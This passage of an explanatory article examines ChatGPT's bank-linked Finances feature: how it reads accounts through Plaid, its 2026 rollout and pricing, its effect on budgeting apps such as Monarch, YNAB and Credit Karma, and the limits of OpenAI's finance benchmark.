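# How ChatGPT's bank-linked finance feature affected budgeting apps and fintech companies

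## What did OpenAI launch, and how does it read bank accounts?

Finances is a ChatGPT feature that links to a user's bank, card, loan and investment accounts. OpenAI released it on May 15, 2026 to US subscribers on its most expensive plan, and began opening it to free users in the US on October 2. Users who link accounts get a page of charts covering their spending, bills, investments and net worth, and can ask questions that ChatGPT answers using those figures.

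Other companies were already selling most of this. A budgeting app, such as YNAB or Monarch, is a stand-alone product that gathers a person's accounts in one place to track spending, budgets, investments or net worth. The firms that make these apps are fintech companies, meaning technology companies whose main business is a financial product or service. Intuit, a much larger fintech company, makes the tax software TurboTax and owns the credit site Credit Karma. It competes for the same customers, but OpenAI also named it as a partner at launch. OpenAI had prepared for the launch a month earlier by acquiring the team behind Hiro, a personal finance start-up, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT now lets Pro users connect bank and investment accounts* (2026).

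OpenAI gets bank data through Plaid, a data aggregator, which is a company that fetches account data from banks for an app with the customer's permission. Plaid supplies more than 9,000 apps and services and maintains connections to more than 12,000 financial institutions, according to *Finances in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature. Budgeting apps can buy the same service. Using Plaid allowed OpenAI, which had no history in banking, to advertise 12,000 institutions on the first day, a number that MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026) and other launch reports repeated. That number is probably an upper limit, because some institutions in Plaid's network do not provide the data that Finances needs, and their customers will not find them in the list.

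### Linking an account

The user opens Finances from the ChatGPT sidebar and selects "Get started", or types "@Finances, connect my accounts" in any conversation. ChatGPT then sends the user to Plaid to pick an institution, sign in and choose which accounts to share. At many large banks, the user signs in on the bank's own page, and Plaid receives a digital token instead of the password. At others, the user types the bank username and password into Plaid's window. A bank may also require the user to enter a security code, agree to new terms or turn on sharing with outside companies before it releases any data.

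Once the bank accepts the request, ChatGPT starts to sync the data and sort the transactions into categories, which usually takes a few minutes but occasionally several hours. Later updates are automatic. ChatGPT reads a synced copy of the data on OpenAI's systems, so if a bank's connection fails, Finances may keep showing figures from the last successful sync. The page displays the time of that sync, so users can check how current a balance is before relying on it. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the copy within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already written about the account stays in the chat history until the user deletes the conversation.

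ChatGPT can make errors when it sorts transactions. If someone buys $400 of groceries on a credit card and then pays the card bill from a checking account, the bank data contain two outgoing payments, and a program that counts both will report $800 of spending. OpenAI says that card payments, transfers, reimbursements and duplicate pending transactions can all distort a spending breakdown. The user can ask which transactions went into the total, tell ChatGPT to reclassify the wrong ones, and have it remember the correction.

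Missing data are harder to fix. A bank may share a balance but withhold older transactions, a loan's interest rate or a payment's due date. ChatGPT cannot get these details through the connection, so the user has to supply them.

### What ChatGPT can see and do

Once a user links accounts, ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities (what the user owes). It cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). This kind of access is usually called read-only. Finances cannot pay a bill, place a trade, change a retirement contribution, open or close an account, or file a tax return.

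The dashboard consists of small panels, which users can reorder or hide. They include:

- spending by category, and this month's spending against recent trends
- upcoming payments, household bills and subscriptions, with the next charge date for each subscription
- net worth over time
- the split of a portfolio between shares, bonds, funds, cash and cryptocurrency, and the day's change in each shareholding

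A panel appears only if the linked accounts supply enough data for it.

Users can ask about their finances from the dashboard or in an ordinary chat. For example, they can ask whether they are staying within their grocery budget, whether any payment went out twice, or how much cash to leave in checking. ChatGPT can use the linked data to answer and may cite the data it used. It cannot access the accounts in temporary chats, which leave no history.

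ChatGPT also keeps "financial memories", which are facts the user tells it that no bank record contains. OpenAI's examples include a loan from the user's parents, rent split with a partner, and a plan to buy a car early next year. Users can also describe things Plaid cannot reach, such as a private loan or a property, and ChatGPT takes them into account in later conversations. Users can view and delete memories from the Finances page. Memories do not update themselves, so a loan balance entered in June will be wrong by December unless the user corrects it.

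OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (an adviser with a legal duty to put the client's interests first), a registered investment adviser, a broker or a tax preparer, and that users remain responsible for their decisions. On the same page, OpenAI still invites questions about paying down card debt or preparing for a mortgage.

### How an answer changes once accounts are linked

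The launch announcement shows two ChatGPT answers to the same request, from a user who wants help saving a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gives generic advice. It suggests setting a target such as $1,500 by August, cutting takeout from five times a week to two, waiting 48 hours before larger purchases, and moving money to savings on payday. It names food, subscriptions and impulse buying as the places to look first.

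With accounts linked, ChatGPT bases its advice on what the user spent between February 1 and May 9, which changes its priorities. Subscriptions and bills come to only about $420 in that period, so ChatGPT advises just a small cleanup. Transportation, which the generic answer did not suggest cutting, comes to about $1,450. ChatGPT then sets a limit for each large category and estimates total savings of about $705 a month. It recommends automatically transferring $500 a month into savings and treating the rest as a stretch goal.

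This is clearly more relevant, but the arithmetic may be less sound. Because the period covers exactly 14 weeks, ChatGPT's totals are easy to convert into monthly averages and compare with the limits it proposes.

| Category | Spent in 14 weeks | Average per month | Proposed monthly limit | Reduction from the average | Saving ChatGPT counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
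| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $2,150 | $667 | $543–$652 | $16–$124 | $125 |

(ChatGPT set the grocery limit by the week, at $125 to $150.)

Together with the $30 that ChatGPT expected from canceled subscriptions, the limits would reduce average spending by between $240 and $345 a month. That is less than half of the promised $705, and it would not cover the $500 transfer. Uneven spending could narrow the gap, because a limit only saves money in months when spending would otherwise exceed it. But spending would have to vary a lot from month to month to close the gap, and ChatGPT gave no monthly figures to show that it did. A user who followed the plan exactly could easily run short of money in the checking account while the savings account grew.

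One example is little evidence of how often ChatGPT makes this mistake, but OpenAI chose it for the announcement. Linking accounts doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, since ChatGPT had the right totals. At launch, GPT-5.5 Thinking handled such conversations by default. It scored 79 out of 100 on OpenAI's own personal finance benchmark. OpenAI has since moved ordinary chats to newer models, so current answers may be better.

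### Rollout and prices

OpenAI opened Finances in stages, always within the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Cheapest plan with access |
|---|---|---|
| May 15 | Pro subscribers, on the web and iPhone | $100 a month |
| June 25–30 | Plus subscribers; Android app added | $20 a month |
| September 21 | Experian credit scores for Plus and Pro | $20 a month |
| October 2 | Free and Go users | Free |

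Some launch reports listed Pro at $100 a month, while Analytics Insight gave $200. Both were correct, because OpenAI had sold Pro only at $200 until April 9, when it added a $100 version, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The two versions had different usage limits, but Thurrott, a technology news site, described their core capabilities as the same. OpenAI offered Finances to "Pro users" without distinguishing between them, so the lowest price for access was $100. OpenAI added a $500 version on September 29, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists all three. The lower tiers, Plus and Go, cost $20 and $8, according to Neowin's April report, *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users*.

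The June expansion to Plus users has no single date. OpenAI wrote in a June 25 update to its launch page that Plus users had the feature, but in its release notes for June 26 it wrote that the feature "is rolling out" to them. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI's personal finance features for ChatGPT expands to more customers*, reported the news on June 30. A gradual release would explain the different dates. Because the dates differ, anyone looking for an effect on share prices or app subscriptions has to examine a period of about a week rather than a single day.

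The October rollout is better documented. OpenAI says it began rolling the feature out to Free and Go users on October 2, on the web, iPhone and Android. In under five months, the lowest price for access had fallen from $100 a month to nothing. The October rollout probably matters more than the May one to budgeting apps that charge a subscription, since few people would have bought a $100-a-month plan to track their spending.

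### Credit scores, and the Intuit functions that have not arrived

The largest addition since launch is the credit score. Experian, one of the three big American credit bureaus, supplies it through a connection separate from Plaid's, and users can have either connection without the other. The user fills in Experian's identity form and authorizes Experian to share their credit report. OpenAI then receives the report and a VantageScore 3.0, which ranges from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning less risk to a lender. Checking the score this way does not lower it. The report and score update monthly, and alerts can flag a new account, inquiry or address between updates.

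ChatGPT can explain which card is lowering a score the most, but it cannot dispute an error or freeze the user's credit. The score it shows may also differ from the one a lender uses, because not every lender uses VantageScore. Paying subscribers got the credit feature first, and OpenAI's help page does not currently limit it to paid plans.

Experian's separate ChatGPT app in the United Kingdom shows the user's credit score inside a secure panel, and the underlying AI model never receives it, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. In the American version, ChatGPT uses the credit data to answer questions, which makes it more useful but also requires more trust from the user.

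Finances has read-only access to bank accounts, but OpenAI has added a separate feature that lets ChatGPT spend money. ChatGPT Wallet, which began rolling out to US Pro subscribers on November 13, lets a user save a card and approve purchases made by a "dot", OpenAI's name for an assistant that keeps working between conversations. The user reviews the merchant, items and total, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. Eligible Plus subscribers could use it from December 2, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's notices.

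Intuit's part was also meant to go beyond reading account data. At launch, OpenAI described a user who asks about credit cards, sees their approval odds and applies, all inside ChatGPT. In another example, a user asks how a stock sale would affect their taxes, gets an estimate and books a session with a local tax expert. Quartz (2026) reported that these functions were on the roadmap, and OpenAI said Intuit support was "coming soon".

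More than six months later, they had not appeared in Finances. OpenAI's release notes from the launch to December 2 announce no Intuit connection, and the help page lists only Plaid and Experian as data sources. The credit score serves a small part of the same purpose, since it shows users what a card issuer is likely to see. But users still cannot open an account through Finances, and although ChatGPT can organize tax records and explain the rules, they have to file elsewhere.

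## How do budgeting apps make money, and where does ChatGPT compete with them?

Companies fund budgeting tools in three main ways. Some charge users a subscription. Others give the tool away and earn referral fees from lenders and card issuers for sending them customers. A few use a free or cheap tool to attract customers to a more profitable business, such as managing investments or making home loans. ChatGPT now offers a similar dashboard for free, which threatens the subscription apps much more than the others because only they sell the dashboard itself.

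### Subscriptions

Four of the best-known subscription apps charge similar prices.

| App | Price for a year, paid up front | Price by the month |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch Core | $99.99 | $14.99 |
| Monarch Plus | $199 | Annual only |
| YNAB | $109 | About $15 |
| Copilot Money | $95 | $13 or $18 |
| Quicken Simplifi | $83.88 | None listed |

The Core prices come from Monarch's *Your first week is on us*. Quicken's *Find the right plan for you* lists Simplifi at $6.99 a month, billed annually, and currently advertises a $3.99 promotion. YNAB lets up to six people share one subscription. Copilot Money states only its annual price. *Copilot Money Renewal*, published by the rival app Mezzi, lists the monthly price as $13 as of late September, while CostBench's *All Copilot Money Plans & Pricing* lists it as $18 but marks it as unverified.

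Monarch does not run ads, sell user data or take referral fees, according to *Monarch Money*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. It makes money by charging for the app, including through financial advisers, who pay $14.99 a month for each client they sponsor, and employers, who buy it as a staff benefit.

Each active user also costs Monarch money. It buys bank data from three aggregators, Plaid, Finicity and MX, and pays separate suppliers for credit reports, home values and car values. Sacra gives no dollar figure for the cost per user, which could rise if banks charge for data. A subscription of about $100 a year presumably covers the cost comfortably, but an app that earns a few dollars per user has much less revenue to cover it.

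### Referral fees

Credit Karma and NerdWallet are free to use and earn money by recommending financial products. If a user takes out a card or loan that the site recommended, the lender pays the site. Credit Karma also sends users to its sister product TurboTax, so it can earn from their tax returns.

Linked bank accounts make these recommendations more valuable. Val Agostino, the chief executive of Monarch, has called Credit Karma "a credit ad platform" and said it wants users to connect their accounts so it can see which cards they already have. Agostino competes with Credit Karma, so the label isn't neutral, but his reasoning is sound, because there is little point in advertising a card to someone who already has it.

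NerdWallet began with articles and product comparisons and is adding net worth tracking. For both companies, the dashboard earns little by itself but gives people a reason to come back between loan or card applications.

### Free tools that support another business

Empower offers account linking, net worth tracking and investment analysis for free, with no time limit. It makes its money by selling wealth management to users with larger portfolios (SavePoint Matt, 2026, *Free Trials Worth Trying*). In a hypothetical case, an adviser who charges 1% a year on a $500,000 portfolio collects $5,000, as much as 50 Monarch subscriptions. Fees of that size can cover free dashboards for many people who never become clients.

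Rocket Money combines two of the models. Its basic app is free, and the premium version costs between $7 and $14 a month. Its parent, Rocket Companies, is best known as a mortgage lender. Sacra's *Monarch's Monetization Dilemma* describes how Rocket Companies can bundle the app with its larger businesses. Rocket Money has more than 10 million members, so even if only a small share later need a mortgage, they could be worth a lot to the parent.

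### Why Intuit closed Mint

Mint was the best-known free budgeting app in the United States, and its closure is the main precedent for what happens when a large company gives away a budgeting tool. Intuit bought Mint for $170 million, about two and a half years after Mint was founded, and planned to use it to bring customers to TurboTax. Mint eventually had 25 million registered accounts, but Intuit announced in November 2023 that it would shut the app down, and did so early the next year.

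In *Why failed*, a discussion with the heads of three rival companies, Asplund puts Mint's revenue at $2 to $3 per user but doesn't say over what period. If the figure is annual, Monarch earns as much from one subscriber as Mint did from 33 to 50 users. Mint would then have brought in at most $75 million a year, even if all 25 million registered accounts had been active. Agostino put Credit Karma's revenue at $1.6 billion.

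Mint's costs didn't fall to match. A budgeting app has to keep fetching transactions while an account is linked and repair bank connections, which often break. Mint's income depended on users accepting offers, so someone who checked a budget every day but never needed a loan was expensive to serve and brought in almost nothing. Agostino, Mint's first product manager, argued that free consumer services work when serving another user costs close to zero, and that budgeting apps cost far more than that.

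This explanation comes from people who sell subscriptions and were recruiting Mint's users at the time. Agostino had also left Mint years before it closed and could only presume that it was still losing money. Intuit had since bought Credit Karma, and Agostino estimated that the two services shared about 40% of their features. Intuit might well have closed Mint, the smaller service, because of that overlap, even if Mint was breaking even.

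Mint's closure suggests that a free budgeting tool needs a strong source of income elsewhere, and that a rich owner won't necessarily keep it going without one. Intuit could easily have afforded to run Mint for longer. Free budgeting tools don't always fail, though, since Credit Karma and Empower still offer them.

OpenAI now has a similar problem. It presumably pays Plaid for free users' data, and it has to run an AI model to answer their questions, a cost Mint never had. Some free users may upgrade to a paid plan. OpenAI has also begun testing ads on the Free and Go plans, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Bank Account Integration Through Plaid for Pro Subscribers*. Finances may be worth its cost if it gets people to use ChatGPT more often, but Intuit had a similar hope for Mint and TurboTax.

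### What each company could lose

Subscription apps are the most directly exposed. If a household cancels Monarch because ChatGPT's dashboard is good enough, Monarch loses the full $99.99 and saves only the cost of that household's data. Sacra already considered large financial companies the biggest structural threat to Monarch, because they can offer budgeting as one feature among many and don't need to profit from it. Sacra does not list ChatGPT as a competitor, but the same reasoning applies to OpenAI.

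The apps could lose revenue even if nobody cancels, because it is harder to raise prices when a free alternative exists. Fortune's reviewer complained that YNAB had raised its price regularly, despite once telling users of an older version that they would keep a rate of $45 a year. Monarch has instead added a more expensive plan for people with complicated finances, with forecasting, business accounts and deeper investment analysis. The plan launched on April 20, almost four weeks before OpenAI released Finances, so it can't have been a response.

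Winning new customers may be the larger problem. Ankur Nagpal, who runs the tax and investing app Carry, said on the same panel as Agostino that some consumer finance apps were spending $600 to $1,000 to win each paying customer. At $100 a year, Monarch and YNAB would need six to ten years of revenue to earn that back, so they rely mostly on word of mouth and free educational material. OpenAI can reach existing ChatGPT users just by adding an item to the sidebar.

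Referral sites could lose more business to ChatGPT's conversations than to its dashboard. If someone asks ChatGPT which credit card suits their spending and then applies on the bank's site, NerdWallet earns nothing, even though that person might once have found the card through a NerdWallet article. ChatGPT also shows users an Experian credit score, so they have one less reason to visit Credit Karma, which is known for its free scores.

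Credit Karma could still gain overall, because the card applications that OpenAI plans to offer inside ChatGPT would run through its owner, Intuit. OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention referral fees, but Intuit would have little reason to provide this service without earning something from it. ChatGPT would then be another source of applicants for Intuit, but not for NerdWallet. The feature hasn't launched, so neither company has gained or lost anything from it yet.

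Empower could lose potential clients because investors who check their portfolios in ChatGPT won't see Empower's offer to manage their money. Its paid management service is at less risk, since ChatGPT's Finances feature cannot place trades or manage money. Rocket Money could lose premium subscribers and some future mortgage customers, but it also cancels subscriptions and negotiates bills for its members, which a dashboard doesn't do.

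Forerunner Ventures, which co-led Monarch's last funding round, argues that the dashboard's complete view of a customer's money could also lead to services in tax, estate planning and investing. Monarch's Plus plan already includes a will for a couple, which the company values at $299. If people start looking at their finances in ChatGPT instead, Monarch would lose the chance to sell them these services as well as the subscription.

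### What a Monarch household would save

Monarch costs $99.99 a year, and ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. For many households thinking of switching from Monarch to Finances, the relevant cost is how much more they would have to pay to get Finances, rather than the full price of Plus.

| Household's situation | Yearly cost with Monarch | Yearly cost with Finances instead | Result of leaving Monarch |
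|---|---|---|---|
| Already pays for Plus and will keep it | $339.99 | $240 | Saves $99.99 |
| Had no paid ChatGPT plan before October 2 | $99.99 | $240 | Pays $140.01 more |
| Has had no paid ChatGPT plan since October 2 | $99.99 | $0 | Saves $99.99 |

Since late June, when the feature reached Plus users, a household that already pays $240 for Plus for work or schoolwork gets Finances at no extra cost. If it cancels Monarch, it saves the full price of that subscription.

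For a household without Plus, the cheaper option in the summer depended on how much it valued Plus's other features. If it would have paid $150 a year for those features, Finances effectively cost the remaining $90 of the $240 annual subscription, slightly less than Monarch. If it had no use for them, Finances cost the full $240, and Monarch was much cheaper.

The October release to free users removed this difference, leaving only Monarch's price to consider. The saving is smaller, about $50 in the first year, for a new customer on one of Monarch's half-price introductory offers, and larger, about $180, for someone who pays monthly.

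Monarch may do things that ChatGPT does not, so the household could still have reason to keep it. The household has to decide whether those features are worth $99.99 a year, and consider how much work switching would take.

### The costs of switching

Budgeting apps take a lot of setting up. A Monarch user can create a rule that splits every Costco purchase between groceries, household goods and children's things, or one that keeps Venmo reimbursements out of the budget. After several years, a household may have dozens of these rules, along with its own categories, savings goals and a long record of corrected transactions. If it switched to ChatGPT, it would have to rebuild all this by explaining it in conversation. If that took five hours, the first year's saving on the subscription would be about $20 per hour of work. In later years, the household would save the same amount with very little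 effort.

A user's transaction history is harder to replace, since ChatGPT can only retrieve as many past transactions as the bank supplies. Most of these apps let users download their records, but Mezzi warns Copilot customers that another app may not be able to import the file or recreate their full history from it. A good import tool can remove much of this difficulty. Monarch had already built one for Mint users before Intuit announced that Mint would close, which helped it gain many of them as customers. OpenAI's help page for Finances doesn't describe an import tool.

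Couples face a further obstacle to replacing Monarch with ChatGPT. One Monarch subscription gives each partner a separate login and lets them mark accounts and transactions as personal or shared, while OpenAI describes no shared household view in Finances. Partners could link the same financial accounts to their own free ChatGPT accounts, but they would have to correct categories separately and could end up with different totals. Sacra points out that canceling Monarch becomes a joint decision when both partners use it.

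YNAB users may also be slower to leave because of the budgeting method the app teaches. Sacra's *Monarch's Annual Billing Creates Lock-In* attributes their loyalty largely to this method. People who have learned to give every dollar a purpose before they spend it may see little use in a tool that mainly reports where the money went.

Since Finances is free, though, a household can link its accounts to ChatGPT, keep using Monarch, and decide whether to cancel when its annual subscription comes up for renewal. This could delay cancellations by many months. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, only about a sixth of Monarch's annual subscribers will have reached a renewal date between October 2 and early December. People choosing their first budgeting app have no rules or history to lose, so any effect of the free version should appear sooner in new sign-ups than in cancellations.

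## Can ChatGPT do the work of a budgeting app?

ChatGPT can do some of the work of a budgeting app. It is probably better than most budgeting apps at answering questions and comparing plans, but worse at keeping a household to a budget, which is what many people pay an app for. About a week after the May launch, Origin, which sells a rival app and so had an interest in the answer, wrote in *Can ChatGPT Replace a Budgeting App?* that the short answer was no. OpenAI has added a lot to ChatGPT since then.

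Whether ChatGPT can do the work of a budgeting app depends on which functions a household needs. The table compares ChatGPT with budgeting apps on each function. Most of these comparisons are based on what each product can do, because few side-by-side tests exist.

| Job | ChatGPT in May 2026 | ChatGPT in November 2026 | Better choice in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering accounts | Through Plaid | Through Plaid, with credit reports from Experian | Monarch, by a little |
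| Sorting transactions | Automatic, with corrections by chat | Same | Apps with fixed rules |
| Keeping to a budget | Suggests limits and checks them on request | Same | YNAB or Monarch |
| Sharing with a partner | No | No | Monarch or YNAB |
| Sending alerts | None announced | Changes to a credit report | Monarch or Rocket Money |
| Tracking investments | Allocation and performance | Same | Close, but Empower for retirement |
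| Planning | Yes | Yes, with newer models and interactive calculators | ChatGPT |
| Canceling subscriptions | No | On some websites, for Plus and Pro users | Rocket Money |

### Gathering and sorting transactions

Finances connects to banks through Plaid, which also connects most major budgeting apps, according to The Next Web. A bank that works with one of those apps will therefore often work with ChatGPT. Monarch has a small advantage because it also buys data from two other aggregators, which may help when Plaid cannot connect to a bank.

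Since September, Finances has also shown data from the user's credit report, which can lag behind linked accounts and make the dashboard look wrong. Suppose someone pays off a $900 card balance. The linked card account may show zero within days, while the credit report shows $900 until the lender next reports to Experian and the monthly update arrives. OpenAI tells users to check the source and date of each figure before comparing them.

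ChatGPT and budgeting apps are harder to compare on sorting transactions. A rule in Monarch treats every matching transaction the same way. Correcting ChatGPT in conversation is easier for an odd case, such as a hotel bill that an employer will repay, but the user has to trust ChatGPT to apply the correction next month. OpenAI gives no error rate for ChatGPT's categories. An occasional mistake hardly matters to someone who wants a rough idea of where their money went, but one misplaced transaction could make someone with $50 left in the grocery budget appear to have overspent.

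### Keeping to a budget

ChatGPT can propose spending limits, and users can ask whether they are on pace to stay within them. But none of the dashboard panels OpenAI listed in November shows spending against a limit the user has set. The closest one compares this month's spending with recent trends, which could mislead someone trying to cut back. If a household has been spending $700 a month at restaurants and wants to get down to $450, a $650 month looks like progress even though it is $200 over budget.

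YNAB users divide their money into categories before they spend it. If a household sets aside $300 for restaurants and spends $330, it has to take the extra $30 from another category, such as clothing. It can also set aside $100 a month toward a $1,200 insurance bill and track the balance. ChatGPT can do the same arithmetic, but the user has to remember to ask.

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks might help with this. On June 17, OpenAI gave paying users an improved version that can check connected apps and notify them of changes worth reporting. Since August 25, free users have been able to create up to three tasks, each running at most once a day. A user could try asking for a report on restaurant spending every Friday, but OpenAI has not said that these tasks work with Finances. Tasks may also pause automatically after a period of inactivity, which is a problem for budgeting because people who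 have stopped looking at their budget most need a warning.

The credit-report alerts in Finances could help a user notice identity theft, but not overspending. The dashboard shows upcoming bills, but the user has to open it to see them. Monarch and Rocket Money can send notifications about large transactions and upcoming bills, so they are better for people who don't check their accounts often.

### Sharing the work with a partner

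Monarch and YNAB are better for couples because ChatGPT has no shared household view. On July 9, OpenAI also stopped letting users create group chats, which partners might have used to use ChatGPT together.

Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at New York University, warned in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts* that linking joint and custodial accounts can expose a spouse's or child's financial information without their consent. Budgeting apps carry a similar risk, since one partner can link a joint account to Monarch without asking the other. But if both partners have a Monarch login, each can at least see what the other has linked.

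### Investments and long-term plans

Finances and Empower are fairly similar for checking a portfolio. Empower's free tools also include retirement projections, so someone close to retirement would probably prefer Empower.

ChatGPT is more useful when the investor has a question. Suppose someone has $100,000 invested, with $72,000 in shares, and wants shares to make up 60%. ChatGPT can work out that they need to move $12,000 into other assets and explain the pros and cons. But according to ConsumerAffairs, financial professionals interviewed by news organizations found that ChatGPT's general guidance was mostly solid but could miss important tax issues, estate planning and strategies suited to the individual. For example, selling the $12,000 of shares could bring a large tax bill if they have risen a lot in value and are in a taxable account.

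Planning is ChatGPT's biggest advantage. At launch, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that ChatGPT could show how a user's monthly spending had changed over a year and draw up a multi-year budget. OpenAI's launch example was a five-year plan for buying a home, based on the user's finances and Chicago housing data. A user can also ask what would happen if one partner went part-time in March and the couple bought a car six months later than planned, which a typical budgeting app has no way to enter.

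Since October, ChatGPT has also been able to include a working calculator in its answers, so users can change the numbers without asking again. The totals are still worth checking, given the arithmetic in OpenAI's own sample savings plan.

This advantage may not last. *Best AI-Powered Finance Apps* (Berger, updated in August) describes budgeting apps adding AI features just as AI companies start linking to bank accounts. Anthropic now has a similar product, which *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compares with OpenAI's.

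### Canceling subscriptions and moving money

Finances can find a subscription but cannot cancel it, though ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, might be able to. On August 25, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a browser in which the agent can act on some websites after the user signs in. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before important steps, such as making a payment. OpenAI's examples include choosing a utility plan and signing up for it, so canceling a streaming service seems possible, but OpenAI published no success rate.

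For now, Rocket Money is the safer choice for canceling subscriptions, because its cancellation service is established. Free ChatGPT users have more reason to prefer Rocket Money, since they got Finances in October but not ChatGPT's ability to act on websites where they are signed in.

ChatGPT's finance feature cannot transfer savings or pay a bill, and Monarch and YNAB do not move money between a user's bank accounts either. With all three, users make a plan in the app and carry it out through their bank.

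### What reviewers found

Schwartz (2026) linked some personal accounts to ChatGPT soon after the finance feature reached Plus users, and reviewed it favorably on July 1 in *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*. Schwartz said ChatGPT turned a spending history into a conversation and gave a new view of where the money went.

In an August follow-up for TechRadar, *ChatGPT Plus costs me $20 a month*, Schwartz went further and asked ChatGPT to find spending that was hard to justify or had gone unnoticed. Canceling services and adopting cheaper habits soon saved more than the $20 monthly fee. This is believable, but $20 is a small amount, and canceling one or two forgotten subscriptions would save that much. Rocket Money's free version might have found some of them too. ChatGPT also had access to only some of Schwartz's finances, so it could have missed waste elsewhere.

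In *I asked AI for financial advice on everyday money decisions*, Caddy (2026) tried ChatGPT as a money coach in July. Caddy found it surprisingly helpful but saw that as a problem, and understood afterwards why regulators were worried. The concern makes sense because people are less likely to check advice that is usually good, and a confident answer about a pension or a loan looks much the same whether it is right or wrong.

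Each of these tests covers one person over a few weeks at most, and a writer who tries a feature for an article will probably pay more attention to their spending than usual. The tests suggest that ChatGPT can point out useful savings, but they show little about how often it makes mistakes or whether people keep using it once the novelty wears off.

### OpenAI's benchmark

The main numerical evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which worked with more than 50 finance professionals to develop grading criteria and assess ChatGPT's answers to difficult personal finance tasks. The score is a weighted combination of accuracy and response quality as judged by experts.

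| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 79 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.5 |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* reports the score for the older GPT-5.3 Instant. That score differs from GPT-5.5 Thinking's by almost 20 points, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. Paying for GPT-5.5 Pro added only 3.5 points, which many users would probably not notice.

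A score of 79 combines quality and accuracy, so it does not mean that 79% of the answers were correct. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the weights or the separate scores. If the two counted equally, a model could reach 79 with 90 for quality and 68 for accuracy, or the other way around. The first model would be much more dangerous because its answers would be well written but often wrong.

The benchmark also can't show whether ChatGPT is better than a budgeting app. OpenAI published no scores for Monarch, YNAB or a human financial planner. Even a perfect score for advice wouldn't show whether ChatGPT sorts a year of real transactions correctly, or whether users act on its advice.

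The published scores are also out of date. OpenAI moved paying users' ordinary chats to GPT-5.6 Sol in August and GPT-6 Sol in October. Free users, the largest potential audience for Finances, now get GPT-6 Luna. The newer models may well do better, but the release notes through October 30 include no personal finance score for any of them.

Independent tests have mostly measured other things. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 60% on FinanceAgent, according to SiliconANGLE, but that benchmark covers professional tasks such as analyzing earnings reports. A model can do well on those and still give poor advice on a family's credit card debt. Which?, a British consumer organization, tested something closer to household advice. Unlike OpenAI's benchmark, its test included a comparison with people, in this case between its own journalists and the free versions of five AI tools, including ChatGPT, on personal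 finance topics. But Finances is not available in Britain, so the test could not cover how ChatGPT handles linked accounts.

### Does a budget change what people spend?

Supporters of apps like YNAB often argue that a dashboard only informs people, while a budgeting method changes what they do. A plausible reason is that a dashboard shows the restaurant bill after the meal, whereas a YNAB user who checks the budget first knows that an expensive dinner will take money from something else.

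The distinction is probably too sharp, because some savings need only information. A person who discovers an unused $15-a-month subscription can cancel it once and save $180 over the next year. Saving on groceries and restaurants, however, requires making the cheaper choice every week.

In OpenAI's sample savings plan, only $30 of the $705 in projected monthly savings came from canceled subscriptions. The other $675, or about 96%, depended on the user spending less on food, shopping and transportation every month. ChatGPT suggested some rules to help, such as waiting 24 hours before buying anything over $75. But it can't enforce them, and a purchase appears in the linked account only after the user has made it.

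One weakness of a strict method is that people have to keep it up. ConsumerAffairs argues that a regular financial checkup may be more valuable than an annual budget that nobody looks at again. ChatGPT could suit regular checkups because many people already open it for other reasons and can ask about their spending while they are there. A household that abandons YNAB after three weeks might get more from a monthly conversation with ChatGPT.

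The evidence that Finances itself changes spending is still anecdotal. Schwartz reported cheaper habits as well as canceled services, and a psychologist quoted in OpenAI's announcement as an early tester said ChatGPT had produced a mortgage repayment plan realistic enough to follow. OpenAI chose which testers to quote, and the psychologist's comment doesn't show that the mortgage was paid off.

Success stories from YNAB users have a similar problem. People who pay $109 a year for a demanding budgeting method have usually already decided to change, so they might have cut their spending with a spreadsheet. A fair test would randomly assign similar households to YNAB, ChatGPT or neither, and compare their total spending a year later. That total would have to include spending on cards the households never linked, since a budget can appear to work when spending has only moved to another card.

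## How many people use ChatGPT for money, and will they link their accounts?

Finances can take business from other companies only if people link their accounts to it, and there appears to be no public count of how many have. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, and surveys suggest that about 15% of American consumers use it to manage their money. Most of these people have probably not linked an account, because ChatGPT answers money questions without one and free users could not link accounts until October 2.

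### The 200 million people who ask about money

At launch, OpenAI said 200 million people come to ChatGPT for help with budgeting, investments, future goals and more. It did not explain how it identified them, so someone who asks once in a month what an index fund is may count as much as someone who plans every paycheck in ChatGPT. In Tom's Guide's *'What sane individual feels comfortable giving this level of access to OpenAI'* (2026), Younker called the number "preposterous" but offered no evidence against it. Plaid's chief technology officer, Robinson, repeated the figure in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance* (2026).

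OpenAI's figure of 200 million is not limited to the United States, the only country where Finances is available. If 15% of the roughly 270 million American adults manage money with ChatGPT, that is about 40 million people. Although OpenAI's figure counts users in a month and the 15% comes from a question about a whole year, the number of Americans likely to consider linking an account is probably much closer to 40 million than to 200 million.

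### The 15% who use it to manage money

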